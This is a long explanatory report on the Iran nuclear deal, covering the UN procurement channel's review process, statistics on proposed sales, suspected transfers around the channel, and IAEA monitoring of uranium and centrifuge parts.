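The defence was weakest on the Additional Protocol, which would become permanent only if Iran's parliament approved it. That vote never took place, so Iran could stop applying the protocol, as it did in February 2021. The critics were right that the expiry dates did not depend on Iran's conduct, but the nuclear limits broke down before they expired. Iran exceeded the limits on its enriched uranium stock and enrichment level in 2019, after the United States had left the deal and twelve years before those limits were due to end.

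### The no-precedent clause

The parties agreed that nothing in the deal should be "considered as setting precedents for any other state" or for rights and obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council repeated this in Resolution 2231 and decided that the clause would still apply if the old sanctions returned.

The clause protected both sides. Western governments had spent years discouraging other countries from enriching uranium and did not want to appear to concede a general right to do so. Iran had accepted inspections and purchasing controls that no other treaty member faced, and the clause let it present them as exceptional. Governments that disliked such intrusion had the same reason to support the clause.

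The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank in Washington, read the clause as a "tacit admission" that the six powers were letting Iran enrich while disagreeing about whether the treaty allowed it. It predicted that countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which had renounced enrichment, would now demand the same terms. Stewart asked instead whether some of the controls on Iran, such as reporting on dual-use trade, should eventually apply more widely, though he expected this to be politically difficult. Even if a clause of this kind stops a government from citing the deal as law, the government can still ask in a negotiation why it should accept less than Iran received.

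### Did Iran really consent?

The deal describes the steps on both sides as "voluntary measures" and presents the limits on enrichment as part of Iran's own long-term plan. The Council had once ordered Iran to stop enriching, but now it endorsed the deal and urged the parties to carry it out. However, it imposed the trade restrictions in Annex B on "all States without exception" under Article 41 of the UN Charter. Exporting countries outside the talks had no more say than before, so only the controls on Iran's own conduct became agreed ones.

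Many American and European officials argued that sanctions had left Iran little choice. Its economy shrank in 2012, its currency lost more than half its market value, and Rouhani won the election partly by promising relief. On this view, Iran signed to get economic relief, and the measures were called voluntary only out of courtesy. Obama had also said repeatedly that military action remained an option.

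Under international law, economic pressure does not invalidate a state's consent. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained by the threat or use of force in breach of the UN Charter. Some governments wanted the rule to cover economic coercion too, but the drafting conference only condemned it in a separate declaration. The Iran deal was not a treaty in any case. The US State Department described it as a set of unsigned political commitments, and this status made it easier for Iran to give its consent and to withdraw it.

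Iranian officials described the deal as an exchange in which both sides had compromised. Saberi spoke of creative solutions and flexibility on all sides. Rouhani said on the day of the agreement that sanctions had hurt people's lives but had not succeeded. Iran had indeed installed 19,000 centrifuges while they were in force. In October 2015, the Iranian parliament approved the deal by 161 votes to 59, with conditions. Iran had also won the right to enrich in practice, which the Council had denied it for nine years, so its government does not seem to have been simply giving in.

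Iran's conduct after 2016 is better evidence of why it accepted the limits than either side's account. Iran kept to the main limits while it was receiving sanctions relief, and for about a year after the United States withdrew in May 2018 and began restoring sanctions. As the pressure increased, Iran did less of what it had promised. This is hard to explain if pressure alone had produced its consent. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the pressure in 2013 came with an offer to accept enrichment and the pressure in 2018 did not. Iran probably negotiated when it did because of the sanctions, and complied because of the benefits.

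Paragraph 26 of the deal records Iran's statement that it would treat renewed or new nuclear sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran cited that paragraph in 2019 when it began to exceed the deal's limits.

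## How did the procurement channel decide on a sale?

From Implementation Day, a company could legally sell Iran a listed machine if the six powers and Iran raised no objection and the Security Council then let their recommendation stand. These seven governments reviewed proposed sales in the Procurement Working Group, which usually met in Vienna. The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS), passed on the files and kept track of the deadlines but had no vote on sales.

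### What needed permission

Under Annex B of Resolution 2231, states needed the Council's advance approval for three kinds of business with Iran:

- Goods: every item on the two Nuclear Suppliers Group lists, and any unlisted item that the exporting state thought could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work outside the deal.
- Services connected with those goods, such as training, technical help, finance and brokering.
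- Iranian investment in other countries' uranium mines or in their production or use of nuclear material and technology.

According to the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017), the official guidance for exporting states, approval of a sale could also cover directly related finance, transport and insurance if the state sent in the details beforehand. Banks and shippers then did not need separate permission. Items on both the dual-use list and the UN's list of missile goods also went through the channel. This mattered because a single Council member could normally hold up a sale of missile goods by objecting, whereas overturning a recommendation from the channel took a resolution.

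The rules did not quite match on military buyers. Annex B covers every item on the dual-use list, whoever buys it. Under the EEAS's *Annex IV*, the part of the deal on the Joint Commission, the working group reviewed dual-use items only if they were for Iran's permitted nuclear programme or another civilian use. *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (Albright and Stricker, 2016), an analysis for the Institute for Science and International Security that was later updated, reports that in a trial run in December 2015 Iran argued, with Russian support, that military purchases were outside the group's remit. That argument would not have won Iran an open sale, because the group could only have passed such a case to the Security Council, where the United States could have vetoed it. An arms factory could also obtain a valid certificate only with a false statement, because the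 Iranian official who certified a purchase had to tick either the nuclear programme or a civilian use.

### The application

Only states could apply, so an exporter went to its own government, which handled the national export licence and emailed a proposal to the UN in New York. Any state could do this, whether or not it had taken part in the deal. If several countries were involved in a sale, the first one that needed permission applied for all of them. Western governments wanted a compulsory online form, but Russia opposed it, according to Albright and Stricker, and the UN settled for an optional form that states could send as an attachment.

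Every proposal had to contain:

- a description of the item;
- contact details for the exporter and the importer;
- the intended use and the place of use, with a certificate signed in Iran;
- the export licence number, the contract date and the transport details, which could follow later but had to arrive before the goods left.

The group's explanatory notes, in the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016), give "tools" as an example of a description that is too general, and warn against giving only a product name. The place of use meant the building where the item would be located, which might be in a different city from the buyer's head office. Applicants could leave out the price. Stewart pointed out that this reassured exporters but could hinder assessment of the sale, and an odd price can be a sign that a buyer is misrepresenting itself.

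The end-use certificate was where Iran took formal responsibility. It had to be a paper document on the letterhead of an Iranian authority, with two handwritten signatures. The buyer signed first, confirming the use and the location and promising to let the exporting state check dual-use items. An official then signed for the government: the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran for nuclear purchases, and the Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade for everything else. (The first UN guidance had named the foreign ministry for civilian goods, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New Guidance on U.N. Procurement Channel Raises Larger Questions about Iran Deal*, an early critique by an American non-proliferation group.)

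The official promised that Iran would not use the item, "and any replica thereof", for weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them, and would not pass it to anyone else in Iran without the exporting state's consent. The mention of replicas reflected Iran's history of building its centrifuge industry by copying a foreign design. Stewart noted that normally only the end user signs such an undertaking. An official's signature allowed the Joint Commission to hold the Iranian government responsible if the goods were diverted. But officials could also sell their signatures, and he advised the Commission to watch who was signing and whether they had links to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel military force.

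### One objection, or silence

The group needed consensus to approve a sale, but under Annex IV a government that said nothing counted as agreeing. A single objection therefore stopped a sale, as Stewart wrote, and a sale went through unless the group denied it in time, as Albright and Stricker wrote.

Each of the seven had 20 working days to approve, reject or ask for more time, and one request was enough to add ten working days. The result then depended on the answers:

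| Answers received | Recommendation to the Security Council |
|---|---|
| All seven approve | Approval, without waiting for the deadline |
| Nobody objects, but some have not answered after 30 working days | Approval |
| At least one objects, and fewer than two participants ask for a referral | Refusal |
| At least one objects, and two participants ask for a referral within 5 working days | The Joint Commission has 10 working days to agree on approval by consensus; if it does not, refusal |

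Running out of time therefore helped the buyer until somebody objected, after which it helped the objector. The texts are less clear about what happened if a government neither answered nor asked for more time by day 20, but under Annex IV, silence counted as approval only at day 30.

Stewart also wrote that any party could take a refusal to the Joint Commission. Iran needed a second participant, presumably Russia or China, to have the sale itself reconsidered. Alone, it could only complain through the separate disputes procedure that the refusal broke the deal. A referral was unlikely to reverse a refusal, because the objecting government also sat on the Commission and could withhold its agreement there. Referrals were mainly useful because the objector was expected to give relevant information about its reasons, as far as confidentiality allowed.

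A state whose proposal was refused could correct it and submit it again. The EEAS coordinator collected the objectors' comments and questions and sent them to the state through the Council.

The IAEA had no vote. It received a copy of proposals for Iran's nuclear programme and could observe the group's discussions of them. A report to the UN Security Council (2018) records that the IAEA attended one of the group's seven meetings in the six months covered.

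The Council then had five working days to reject the recommendation. Under the UN Security Council's *Security Council tasks under Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2016), any member could call for a vote to do so and was expected to explain why. Rejection required a resolution, which needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia or China could therefore veto the rejection of a sale, but could not force a sale through the working group.

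Each of the five permanent members had a vote in the working group and could veto a sale there, so at first none of them needed the Council stage to stop one. The United States lost its seat, and with it this veto, when it left the deal in May 2018. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel* explained that the United States then had to rely on the remaining members to reject an application, and that only a Council resolution could undo an approval. The United States could still threaten the companies involved with its own sanctions.

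### An illustrative sale

Most of the early proposals came from Germany, and many were for the Iranian car industry. In an invented but typical case, a German company wants to sell a computer-controlled milling machine to a maker of gearbox parts near Tehran. The machine is on the dual-use list because it is precise enough to cut centrifuge components too.

The manufacturer applies to Germany's export control office. German officials explained at an event described in VCDNP's *JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2018) that the office requires the Iranian certificate before it will proceed. The buyer and the industry ministry sign the certificate. Germany also agrees with Iran and the buyer on how its officials could inspect the machine later. The table counts calendar days from the Monday when Germany submits the proposal. It assumes that the proposal is in English, so it needs no translation, and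 that there are no public holidays.

| Calendar day | Working day of review | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | Germany emails the proposal to the UN, which forwards it to Vienna |
| 1 | 0 | The EEAS sends it to the seven governments and the clock starts; the IAEA gets no copy, because the use is civilian |
| 9 | 6 | Germany, Iran, Russia and China have approved |
| 25 | 18 | Britain, unsure who owns part of the buyer, asks for ten more working days |
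| 29 | 20 | The first deadline passes; France has approved, the United States has not answered |
| 35 | 24 | Germany supplies ownership records and drawings of the parts |
| 43 | 30 | Britain has approved and the United States has still not answered; as nobody has objected, the group recommends approval |
| 44 | | The EEAS sends the recommendation to the Council |
| 51 | | No resolution has rejected it, so the sale is approved |

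Germany votes on its own proposal, since no rule prevents it from doing so. The UN then sends Germany a letter with a reference number, which the company can show to customs officers. Once Germany has supplied any missing transport details, the machine can leave. Germany must report the delivery to the Council and the IAEA within ten days.

If Britain had objected on day 25 instead of asking for time, nobody could have extended the review, and it would have closed on day 29. Iran and Russia could have asked by day 36 for a referral to the Joint Commission, which would have had until day 50 to agree. Without Britain's consent, the sale would still have been refused. The German company could have reapplied with the ownership records attached.

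### Sales that skipped the review

Some transfers needed only a notification. The first group of these continued the old exceptions for light-water reactors, the type at Bushehr, including dual-use goods meant only for them. Suppliers had to notify the Council and the IAEA within ten days of delivery. The exemption extended to new reactors as well as the existing one, and the UN Security Council (2022) still listed help with expanding the Bushehr plant among the projects it covered.

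The second group covered three jobs that the deal required: converting two centrifuge cascades at Fordow to make stable isotopes (non-radioactive forms of elements, used in medicine and industry), rebuilding the Arak reactor, and shipping out Iran's surplus enriched uranium in exchange for natural uranium. For these jobs, suppliers had to notify the Council and the Joint Commission ten days in advance. In both groups, suppliers also needed the right to check how Iran used the goods.

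Albright and Stricker thought the exemptions for Fordow and Arak were a serious mistake. They blamed Russia, which was to do the work at Fordow, and China, which led the work at Arak, for obtaining them, and said the United States and the Europeans had given way. Iranian engineers visiting Russia to discuss isotopes could learn things that also apply to uranium centrifuges. Other governments would be notified of exempted transfers but could not vote on them. Albright and Stricker doubted that Russia and China would report everything, because both had obstructed UN investigators in the past. They proposed that any one member of the working group should be able to block an exempted transfer too.

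The exemptions left the other governments with more control than this suggests, at least at Arak. Under Annex IV, the Joint Commission had to approve the rebuilt reactor's final design and its fuel design. The United States and the Europeans could settle what kind of reactor Iran would get, and gave up only the right to approve its pumps and vessels one by one. A separate vote on each part would also have let any participant delay a conversion that all of them wanted Iran to finish. The objection is stronger at Fordow, where the Commission was to receive information about the projects in advance but the texts do not give it the same power of approval. Separating isotopes also uses the same basic machine as enriching uranium, and know-how is harder to inspect than a reactor vessel.

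### Checking the goods in Iran

Iran had promised to let the IAEA check trigger-list items and the exporting state check dual-use ones. The Joint Commission could provide experts to help an exporting state with its checks if the state asked for them, or if the Commission decided they were needed when it approved the sale. This helped governments that had no one able to tell whether a vacuum furnace was being used for the purpose stated on its certificate.

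Annex B required the exporting state to obtain a right to check every item the Council approved, including unlisted ones. But Iran's undertakings in Annex IV refer only to listed items, as does the paragraph on checks in the standard end-use certificate. A state selling an unlisted item therefore had to negotiate its own right to check it.

Even for listed goods, an exporting state had to be able to make a check but was not required to do so. On the application form, the state ticked a box to confirm that it had the right to check and could exercise it, and it could add details if it wished. The Joint Commission left the exporting state and Iran to agree on how a check would work, and set no deadline for one. Stewart expected the cost of visits to deter some states from exporting at all. Albright and Stricker worried that some governments would sell readily and never check. They named China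 as a likely example, and knew of no reported check by any country when they updated their analysis in 2017. They wanted every member of the working group to have the right to inspect dual-use goods and to report the results to the UN and the IAEA.

That change would have strengthened the system considerably. In the example above, Britain could delay or stop the sale of the milling machine, but it could not go to Iran to check the machine after delivery. Only Germany could, and a government that has just helped one of its companies win an order has little to gain from finding that the buyer lied.

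### Trade secrets and old refusals

The working group's members included the governments of competing exporters. A proposal from Germany showed China and France which Iranian factory was buying what equipment, and from whom. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Statement on Confidentiality* therefore committed members to prevent leaks and not to use what they read for commercial advantage. The coordinator marked the files "PWG in Confidence", and members of the Security Council also had to keep them confidential. The statement contains no penalty for breaking these promises.

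Secrecy also made it harder for outsiders to judge the channel. The Joint Commission reported to the Council every six months on the status of each proposal, but the reasons for a refusal could stay private. The Wisconsin Project contrasted this with the old Panel of Experts, whose reports had publicised Iran's smuggling methods and named the companies involved.

Governments also argued about how much use to make of earlier export refusals. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse an export licence. If a second country then receives an order for the same or a similar item from the same buyer, it is supposed to consult the first before selling. By 2016 there were many such refusals on record concerning Iranian companies. Albright and Stricker report that Russia proposed deleting all these records. They thought this would needlessly discard information, since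 a reviewer with only weeks to decide would want to know that another country had already refused the buyer, and why. They asked for a space on the application form where the exporting state would declare any earlier refusal and say whether it had consulted the country concerned, but the published form has no such space.

There were reasonable grounds for treating the old refusals with caution, but not for deleting the records. Between 2008 and 2016 the Council had banned nearly all dual-use exports to Iran, so a refusal from those years may mean only that the exporting country obeyed the ban. Some of the early German proposals appear to have involved equipment that Germany had refused to license before the deal and could now approve. Iran sat in the working group but not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so declaring refusals on the form would have revealed to Iran which of its buyers foreign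 governments distrusted. The six powers could have kept the records and consulted one another privately, giving more weight to refusals based on evidence about a particular buyer than to those that followed from the general ban.

### Was there enough time to check?

Several agencies in each capital had to share the twenty working days for examining an order. Officials told Albright and Stricker that each agency typically had between one and five days. In that time an analyst had to find out who owned the buyer, whether it had appeared in earlier smuggling cases, and whether a car-parts firm really needed such a precise machine. Links to the Revolutionary Guards were especially hard to judge, because the Guards have interests across much of the Iranian economy and a link does not prove that a machine will end up in a weapons plant.

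The figures suggest that reviewers needed the extra time. VCDNP reported in 2017 that reviews had taken between 42 and 58 calendar days, with an average of 47, and the facilitator's briefing for the UN Security Council (2017) gives an average of 46. Without an extension, the sale in the example would have taken at most 37 days, so even the fastest review took longer than the basic timetable allowed. Translation and public holidays may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Erik Marzolf, a UN official at the Vienna event, said that the system had processed every proposal in due time. He was answering exporters who feared long delays, and did not address whether the analysts had been able to finish their work.

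Albright and Stricker wanted the review lengthened by several weeks, which needed the agreement of the whole Joint Commission, including Iran. In the meantime, they advised the United States and the Europeans to refuse any sale they had not had time to investigate and let the exporter resubmit it. The rules allowed this because one refusal was enough to block a sale and a second application started a new review period. A government with doubts could therefore get more time by making Iran wait. The short deadline was more dangerous when a hurried search turned up nothing suspicious, because then nobody had a reason to object, and the remaining check was whatever the exporting state might find if it later visited the factory.

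## Why did so few sales pass through the channel?

Exporting countries submitted 42 proposals in the channel's first three years, little more than one a month, so the analysts had few files to read, though they had little time for each. According to the United Nations' *Sixth report of the Secretary-General* (2018), by 6 December 2018 the Security Council had approved 28 and not approved 4, the proposing states had withdrawn 9, and 1 remained under review.

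*Implementation of UNSCR 2231 (2015) three years on* (Scott, 2018) compiled the figures to 2018 from the UN's half-yearly reports. The last two rows come from later reports by the UN and the Council's facilitator. The outcomes are running totals.

| Period ending | New proposals | Total so far | Approved | Not approved | Withdrawn | Under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2016 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
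| 30 December 2016 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 June 2017 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 December 2017 | 8 | 24 | 16 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 June 2018 | 13 | 37 | 24 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 December 2018 | 5 | 42 | 28 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 13 June 2019 | 2 | 44 | 29 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| December 2019 | 0 | 44 | 30 | 5 | 9 | 0 |

Some outside accounts give different figures. Lincy and Mostatabi (2018), in *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel*, counted two refusals by June 2018, but the outcomes add up to 37 only if there were three. Scott writes in her commentary that there were no new approvals in the second half of 2018, but her table shows four.

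Kridelka (2020), in *Letter dated 3 December 2020 from the Security Council Facilitator*, passed on a report of three more proposals since June 2020, all from one country, and one left over from earlier that year. That brought the total to at least 48. By the middle of the decade the working group had no proposals to review, but it still met five times between December 2024 and May 2025. Sekeris (2025), in *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council*, put the number of meetings since 2016 at 99. No proposals arrived in the second half of 2025 either, according to the United Nations, and the facilitator's mandate ended on 18 October.

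### What Iran bought, and from whom

By June 2017, 16 proposals had been submitted, and Albright and Stricker reported the declared purpose of each. Six were for the Iranian car industry and two for oil and gas. Aluminium can making, cement, medicines, the dental industry and the nuclear programme accounted for one each. The other three were for display or demonstration.

The goods included machine tools, a coordinate measuring machine (which checks the dimensions of finished parts), frequency changers (which control the speed of motors, including those in centrifuges), capacitors, carbon fibre and a pump. About two thirds of the proposals came from Germany and the rest from three other countries. One of them, Russia, got approval to send Iran yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate, as payment for heavy water. *Letter dated 21 June 2019 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Pecsteen de Buytswerve,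 2019) reported that two years later only five countries had used the channel, some of which were not parties to the deal.

The UN's count of five refusals leaves out other cases in which governments turned Iran down. Kazakhstan considered supplying 950 tonnes of natural uranium, but the six powers advised it not to submit a proposal because they would not approve one. Albright and Stricker also describe two cases in which Iran's atomic energy organisation approached foreign suppliers for sensitive items and a government made clear that it would refuse the exports.

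The count also leaves out the exempted nuclear work at Bushehr, Fordow and Arak, for which suppliers only had to notify the Council. Between June 2018 and December 2019 the Council received 17 such notifications, most of them for light-water reactors, and 7 proposals. The negotiators had designed the channel for both nuclear and civilian purchases, but it dealt mainly with factory equipment, while most of the foreign supplies for Iran's nuclear plants legally bypassed it.

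The Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)* says many officials had expected a flood of requests, though it gives no figure. Saberi, Iran's representative in the working group, also said in 2017 that there had been fewer cases than expected. The UN reviewed far more Iraqi imports, many thousands of contracts, under the oil-for-food programme of 1996 to 2003, but that total is a poor guide to how many proposals Iran should have generated. The Iraqi programme covered nearly everything the country bought with its oil money, including food and medicine, while an Iranian importer needed approval only for goods on two technical lists, or for unlisted goods that worried the exporting state.

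### Goods that went around the channel

In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN that it had seized four shipments of dual-use goods on their way to Iran in 2016 and 2017. The same month the United States reported that two other commodities had reached Iran without the Council's approval. The UN then asked the governments of the manufacturing and exporting countries what they knew. The table gives their answers as of June 2019.

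| Goods | Reported by | Answer from the countries concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cylindrical pieces of tungsten | UAE (seized) | Not on the list, because they contained no more than 90% tungsten |
| 10 capacitors | UAE (seized) | Not on the list, because their ratings fell below the thresholds |
| 1 mass spectrometer, which measures the isotopes in a sample | UAE (seized) | On the list; investigation continuing |
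| 1 titanium rod | UAE (seized) | Not on the list, according to the exporter; officials needed to examine the rod to confirm this |
| Carbon fibre, shipped in 2017 | United States | Not on the list |
| At least 50 tonnes of aluminium alloys, shipped in 2016 and 2017 | United States | The manufacturing country's firms had not sent them; the re-exporting country had no indication that they were on the list |

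Lincy and Mostatabi, who work on the Wisconsin Project's Iran research, concluded from the first reports that Iran might still be relying on its old smuggling networks. King's College London's *Latest report of the UNSG on UNSCR2231* (2018) found that Iran had violated the resolution, "albeit in a relatively narrow and technical way". Both judgements came before the answers in the table. Based on those answers, only one shipment clearly needed approval, and the Emirates had stopped it. The Washington Institute's *In the Scramble to Save the Iran Deal, Don't Forget Procurement* wrongly says that Iran received the four Emirati shipments.

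The answers do not clear Iran completely, because most settle only whether an item met the technical thresholds of the dual-use list, and some unlisted goods also needed approval. Iran uses aluminium for its IR-1 rotors, and its buyers had a history of ordering goods just below the thresholds. Confirming that fifty tonnes of aluminium alloy was not on the list does not show whether it went into window frames or rotors.

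### Who could look into it

In each of these cases, the country that had made or exported the goods decided whether its own companies had broken the rules. Nobody outside checked its decision, as the Washington Institute pointed out in December 2018. Admitting to an unapproved sale would embarrass the government and one of its exporters, so it had some reason to read the thresholds generously. But it also had the product specifications, which Emirati customs officers may not have had. It is unclear from the public record whether Emirati officials were mistaken or the other governments were lenient.

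UN staff could have narrowed this down by examining the goods. They had travelled to Saudi Arabia to inspect missile debris, but Lincy and Mostatabi saw no sign that the staff had asked for access to the items in the Emirates. Albright and Stricker reported in 2017 that the UN was having trouble getting access to goods that governments had intercepted, and that governments were sharing little of what they knew. The Panel of Experts, which used to do this work, no longer existed.

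Iran responded to the allegations by saying that the exporting state was responsible for seeking approval. The rules do give the exporting state this responsibility, and according to the Washington Institute, Iran had insisted on it during the negotiations. King's College London replied that an Iranian ministry must sign an end-use certificate for every such purchase, so Iran's government cannot claim ignorance of what its companies import. That is true when the buyer goes to the ministry, but a smuggler's customer would not ask for a certificate, and the ministry might then not know about the order.

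Even a proven breach would have been hard to punish. The deal had no procedure for making Iran return goods, and the only penalty it specified was the return of all UN sanctions, which no government was likely to demand over an item such as a mass spectrometer. Lincy and Mostatabi suggested applying the channel's rules retroactively. The exporting state would request a certificate, check how Iran was using the item, and could ask Iran to return it until the Council approved the sale. Albright and Stricker wanted smaller penalties, such as slower approvals for other purchases.

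### Testing the explanations against the numbers

Proposals rose unevenly until mid-2018, fell to zero by the end of 2019 and picked up a little in 2020. The slow start and the later fall seem to have had different causes.

At the VCDNP event in June 2017, Saberi gave several reasons for the slow start. Iran and the other participants had more urgent work before Implementation Day, so serious preparation began only afterwards. Iran then needed time to decide which authorities would sign the certificates. Companies and banks had to learn the procedure, and sales take time to negotiate. The number of proposals supports his account, rising from one in the channel's first six months to ten in the half-year in which he spoke.

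Exporters gradually learning that the channel existed would produce the same pattern. King's College London found that sellers, and in some cases national authorities, did not know about it. In June 2018 the United Nations called on governments to make it better known, after hearing from them at its own events. Confusion about trade with Iran was certainly common. In 2018 British customs seized a consignment of seals and O-rings bound for Iran without a licence, and the exporter then applied for one and got it. But German companies already knew the procedure by the summer of 2018, so ignorance cannot explain the fall.

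Saberi also argued that Iranian demand was weak. After years of sanctions, he said, factories had learned to make the equipment themselves or had changed their production lines to do without it, and would return to foreign suppliers only when they trusted the new arrangement. This is plausible for a car-parts maker that had already replaced a German machine. But it is also the most convenient explanation for a government suspected of buying outside the channel, and nobody has published an independent measure of Iranian demand. If Saberi was right, purchases should have grown slowly as confidence returned, and they roughly did until June 2018.

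Most international banks avoided Iranian business throughout, which probably kept the numbers low in good years and bad. Some sales that the Council approved may also have failed because no bank would take the payment. The UN's totals would not show this, since they record permissions, not deliveries.

The procedure was not getting harder. Reviews took an average of 47 calendar days in 2017 and, according to the United Nations (2019), 50 in 2019. By then the Council had approved 30 of the 35 proposals it had decided on. Exporters applied less often after the United States gave up its seat in the working group on 9 May 2018, which suggests that they had not been holding back because they expected an American objection.

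This leaves the threat of American sanctions as the best explanation for the fall. Three countries submitted 13 proposals, the most in any period, in the half-year that ended a month after President Donald Trump announced the withdrawal. One country submitted five in the next half-year, according to *Letter dated 30 November 2018 from the Security Council Facilitator* (van Oosterom, 2018). The United States restored its sanctions in two stages, in August and November 2018, and buyers in the car industry, the channel's biggest customer, were among those exposed. The Washington Institute thought in December 2018 that the sanctions might be deterring applicants but wanted to see the next UN reports first. Those reports recorded two new proposals and then none.

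Notifications of exempted nuclear work held steady while commercial proposals largely stopped. Suppliers sent the Council five in the second half of 2018, seven in the first half of 2019 and five in the second. The United States had waived its sanctions for much of this work, and in May 2019 it allowed projects at Arak, Fordow and the existing Bushehr reactor to continue for renewable periods of 90 days, though any expansion of Bushehr could be sanctioned. Trade with Iran thus continued where the United States tolerated it, but the two kinds of trade also differed in other ways, since Russia had long-running state contracts at Bushehr and a German toolmaker could decline an order.

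The numbers are so small that one or two busy exporters could shift them. Some companies may also have rushed to apply in early 2018, after Trump warned in January that he would leave the deal unless it changed, which would exaggerate the drop that followed. The threat did not deter everyone, as there were at least four proposals in 2020, but Russia took it seriously. In June 2019 it told the Council that threatening companies for using a procedure the Council had approved was unprecedented, and it proposed "special security mechanisms" to shield applicants. The working group had been discussing practical measures since January 2019 and was still discussing them eleven months later, according to its report to the Council in Pecsteen de Buytswerve (2019), *Letter dated 4 December 2019 from the Security Council Facilitator*.

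Smuggling may have taken the place of legal purchases. The Washington Institute described a trap in which Iranian firms kept their old smuggling networks because foreign banks and suppliers avoided the firms, while the deception gave banks and suppliers a reason to stay away. German intelligence agencies supplied the firmest evidence that the networks survived. Lincy and Mostatabi cite a 2018 report from the state of Baden-Württemberg, which describes Iranian front companies buying measuring devices and vacuum and control technology through China, Malaysia, Turkey and the Emirates. But those goods were mostly for missiles, and Iran had little hope of buying missile equipment openly, however well the channel worked.

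The timing of the reported nuclear shipments does not fit the smuggling theory well. The shipments that the Emirates and the United States reported all dated from 2016 and 2017, when legal applications were increasing. In 2019, when applications stopped and a buyer had most reason to turn to smugglers, the United Nations received no new reports of unapproved transfers. This is weak evidence in Iran's favour, because governments chose whether to report transfers. The United States made its report only weeks before it left the deal, when it had an obvious interest in evidence of cheating.

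### What an approved sale proved

The working group approved sales on paper. Checking that a machine then stayed in the right factory required end-use verification, and there is no sign that any took place. Albright and Stricker found in 2017 that no country had reported a check. The Joint Commission's reports to the Council from 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2025 list meetings, proposals and outcomes, but no checks. Exporting states had no duty to publish their checks, so German officials could have made a visit without reporting it.

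The number of proposals is even harder to interpret. It would have been low if Iran had given up secret purchases and had little money for new machinery, but also if Iran was buying its sensitive goods through front companies. Distinguishing these two cases would require an independent estimate of how much listed equipment Iranian industry was importing. Customs statistics can't provide one because their categories are much broader than those on the control lists and group the most precise milling machines with ordinary ones.

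The channel did make it possible to show a breach without proving what Iran meant to do with an item. It was enough that a listed item had turned up in Iran without the Council's approval, outside the exempted projects. Someone still had to find the item and establish that it was on the list. Emirati customs and the manufacturing country did this for the mass spectrometer, but fourteen months after the Emirates reported the seizure, the manufacturing country was still investigating how the instrument came to be on its way to Iran.

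## How did inspectors watch Iran's declared nuclear programme?

Governments judged Iran's imports mainly from documents, but IAEA inspectors were present at the declared nuclear sites all year, with their own instruments on the pipes and seals on the storerooms. They tried to track the uranium and the centrifuges from start to finish, so that Iran could not remove a useful quantity of either without leaving a gap in the record.

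Inspectors relied on three legal sources, which the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2015) treats separately. The safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, covered the nuclear material at declared plants. The Additional Protocol let inspectors visit mines and centrifuge workshops at short notice. The deal added limits on quantities and continuous monitoring of items that ordinary safeguards hardly cover, such as ore concentrate and centrifuge parts. Iran could therefore drop many of the controls and still be bound by its safeguards agreement.

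The periods in the table come from the EEAS's *Annex I*, the part of the deal on nuclear measures, and run from January 2016.

| Stage | What inspectors checked | How | Main legal basis | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ore concentrate | Output, purchases, stocks, and delivery to Isfahan | Seals, cameras, Iran's records | Deal | 25 |
| Conversion at Isfahan | Uranium received and hexafluoride made | Weighing, sampling | Safeguards agreement | No end date |
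| Rotor tubes and bellows | Every item, and the machines that make them | Counting, numbering, seals, cameras | Deal | 20 |
| Spare centrifuges | Whether any left the store | Seals, cameras | Deal | 15 |
| Natanz cascades | Number of machines and enrichment level | Daily access, online monitor, samples | Safeguards agreement and deal | 10 for the number, 15 for the level and daily access |
| Enriched stock | Total quantity | Weighing, sampling | Safeguards agreement; limit from the deal | 15 |
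| Heavy water | Stock and output | Measurement, visits | Deal | 15 for the duty to export the surplus |

### From the mill to the conversion plant

Ordinary safeguards require a state to do little more than report certain imports and exports of uranium concentrate, which mills make from ore, according to the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2015. A government could therefore supply a secret plant with concentrate that inspectors had never counted. To close this gap, the deal let the IAEA check for 25 years that all concentrate Iran produced or bought went to the conversion plant at Isfahan.

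In February 2017 inspectors verified that 125.4 tonnes of natural uranium had arrived in Iran, and tracked it to Isfahan. The uranium was Russia's payment for heavy water that had gone through the procurement channel, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* (Albright and Stricker, 2017). It was enough for about twenty significant quantities, at about 6,100 kg each, if Iran had had the centrifuges to enrich it all.

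Once the Isfahan plant had purified the uranium, ordinary safeguards let inspectors measure the hexafluoride as it left in steel cylinders and compare the amounts with what arrived at Natanz.

### Counting rotors

A centrifuge contains no uranium until somebody connects it, so accounting for nuclear material cannot reveal how many machines a country has built. The deal therefore called for tracking two centrifuge parts for twenty years: rotor tubes and bellows, the thin flexible joints that connect several tubes into a longer rotor. Iran gave the IAEA an inventory of all its tubes and bellows, and inspectors counted and numbered them.

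Iran also declared the equipment that makes them: flow-forming machines (which shape metal tubes), filament-winding machines (which wind carbon fibre), and the mandrels around which both build the tube. The IAEA monitored this equipment continuously. It also sampled and tested the carbon fibre that Iran used, as its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) records.

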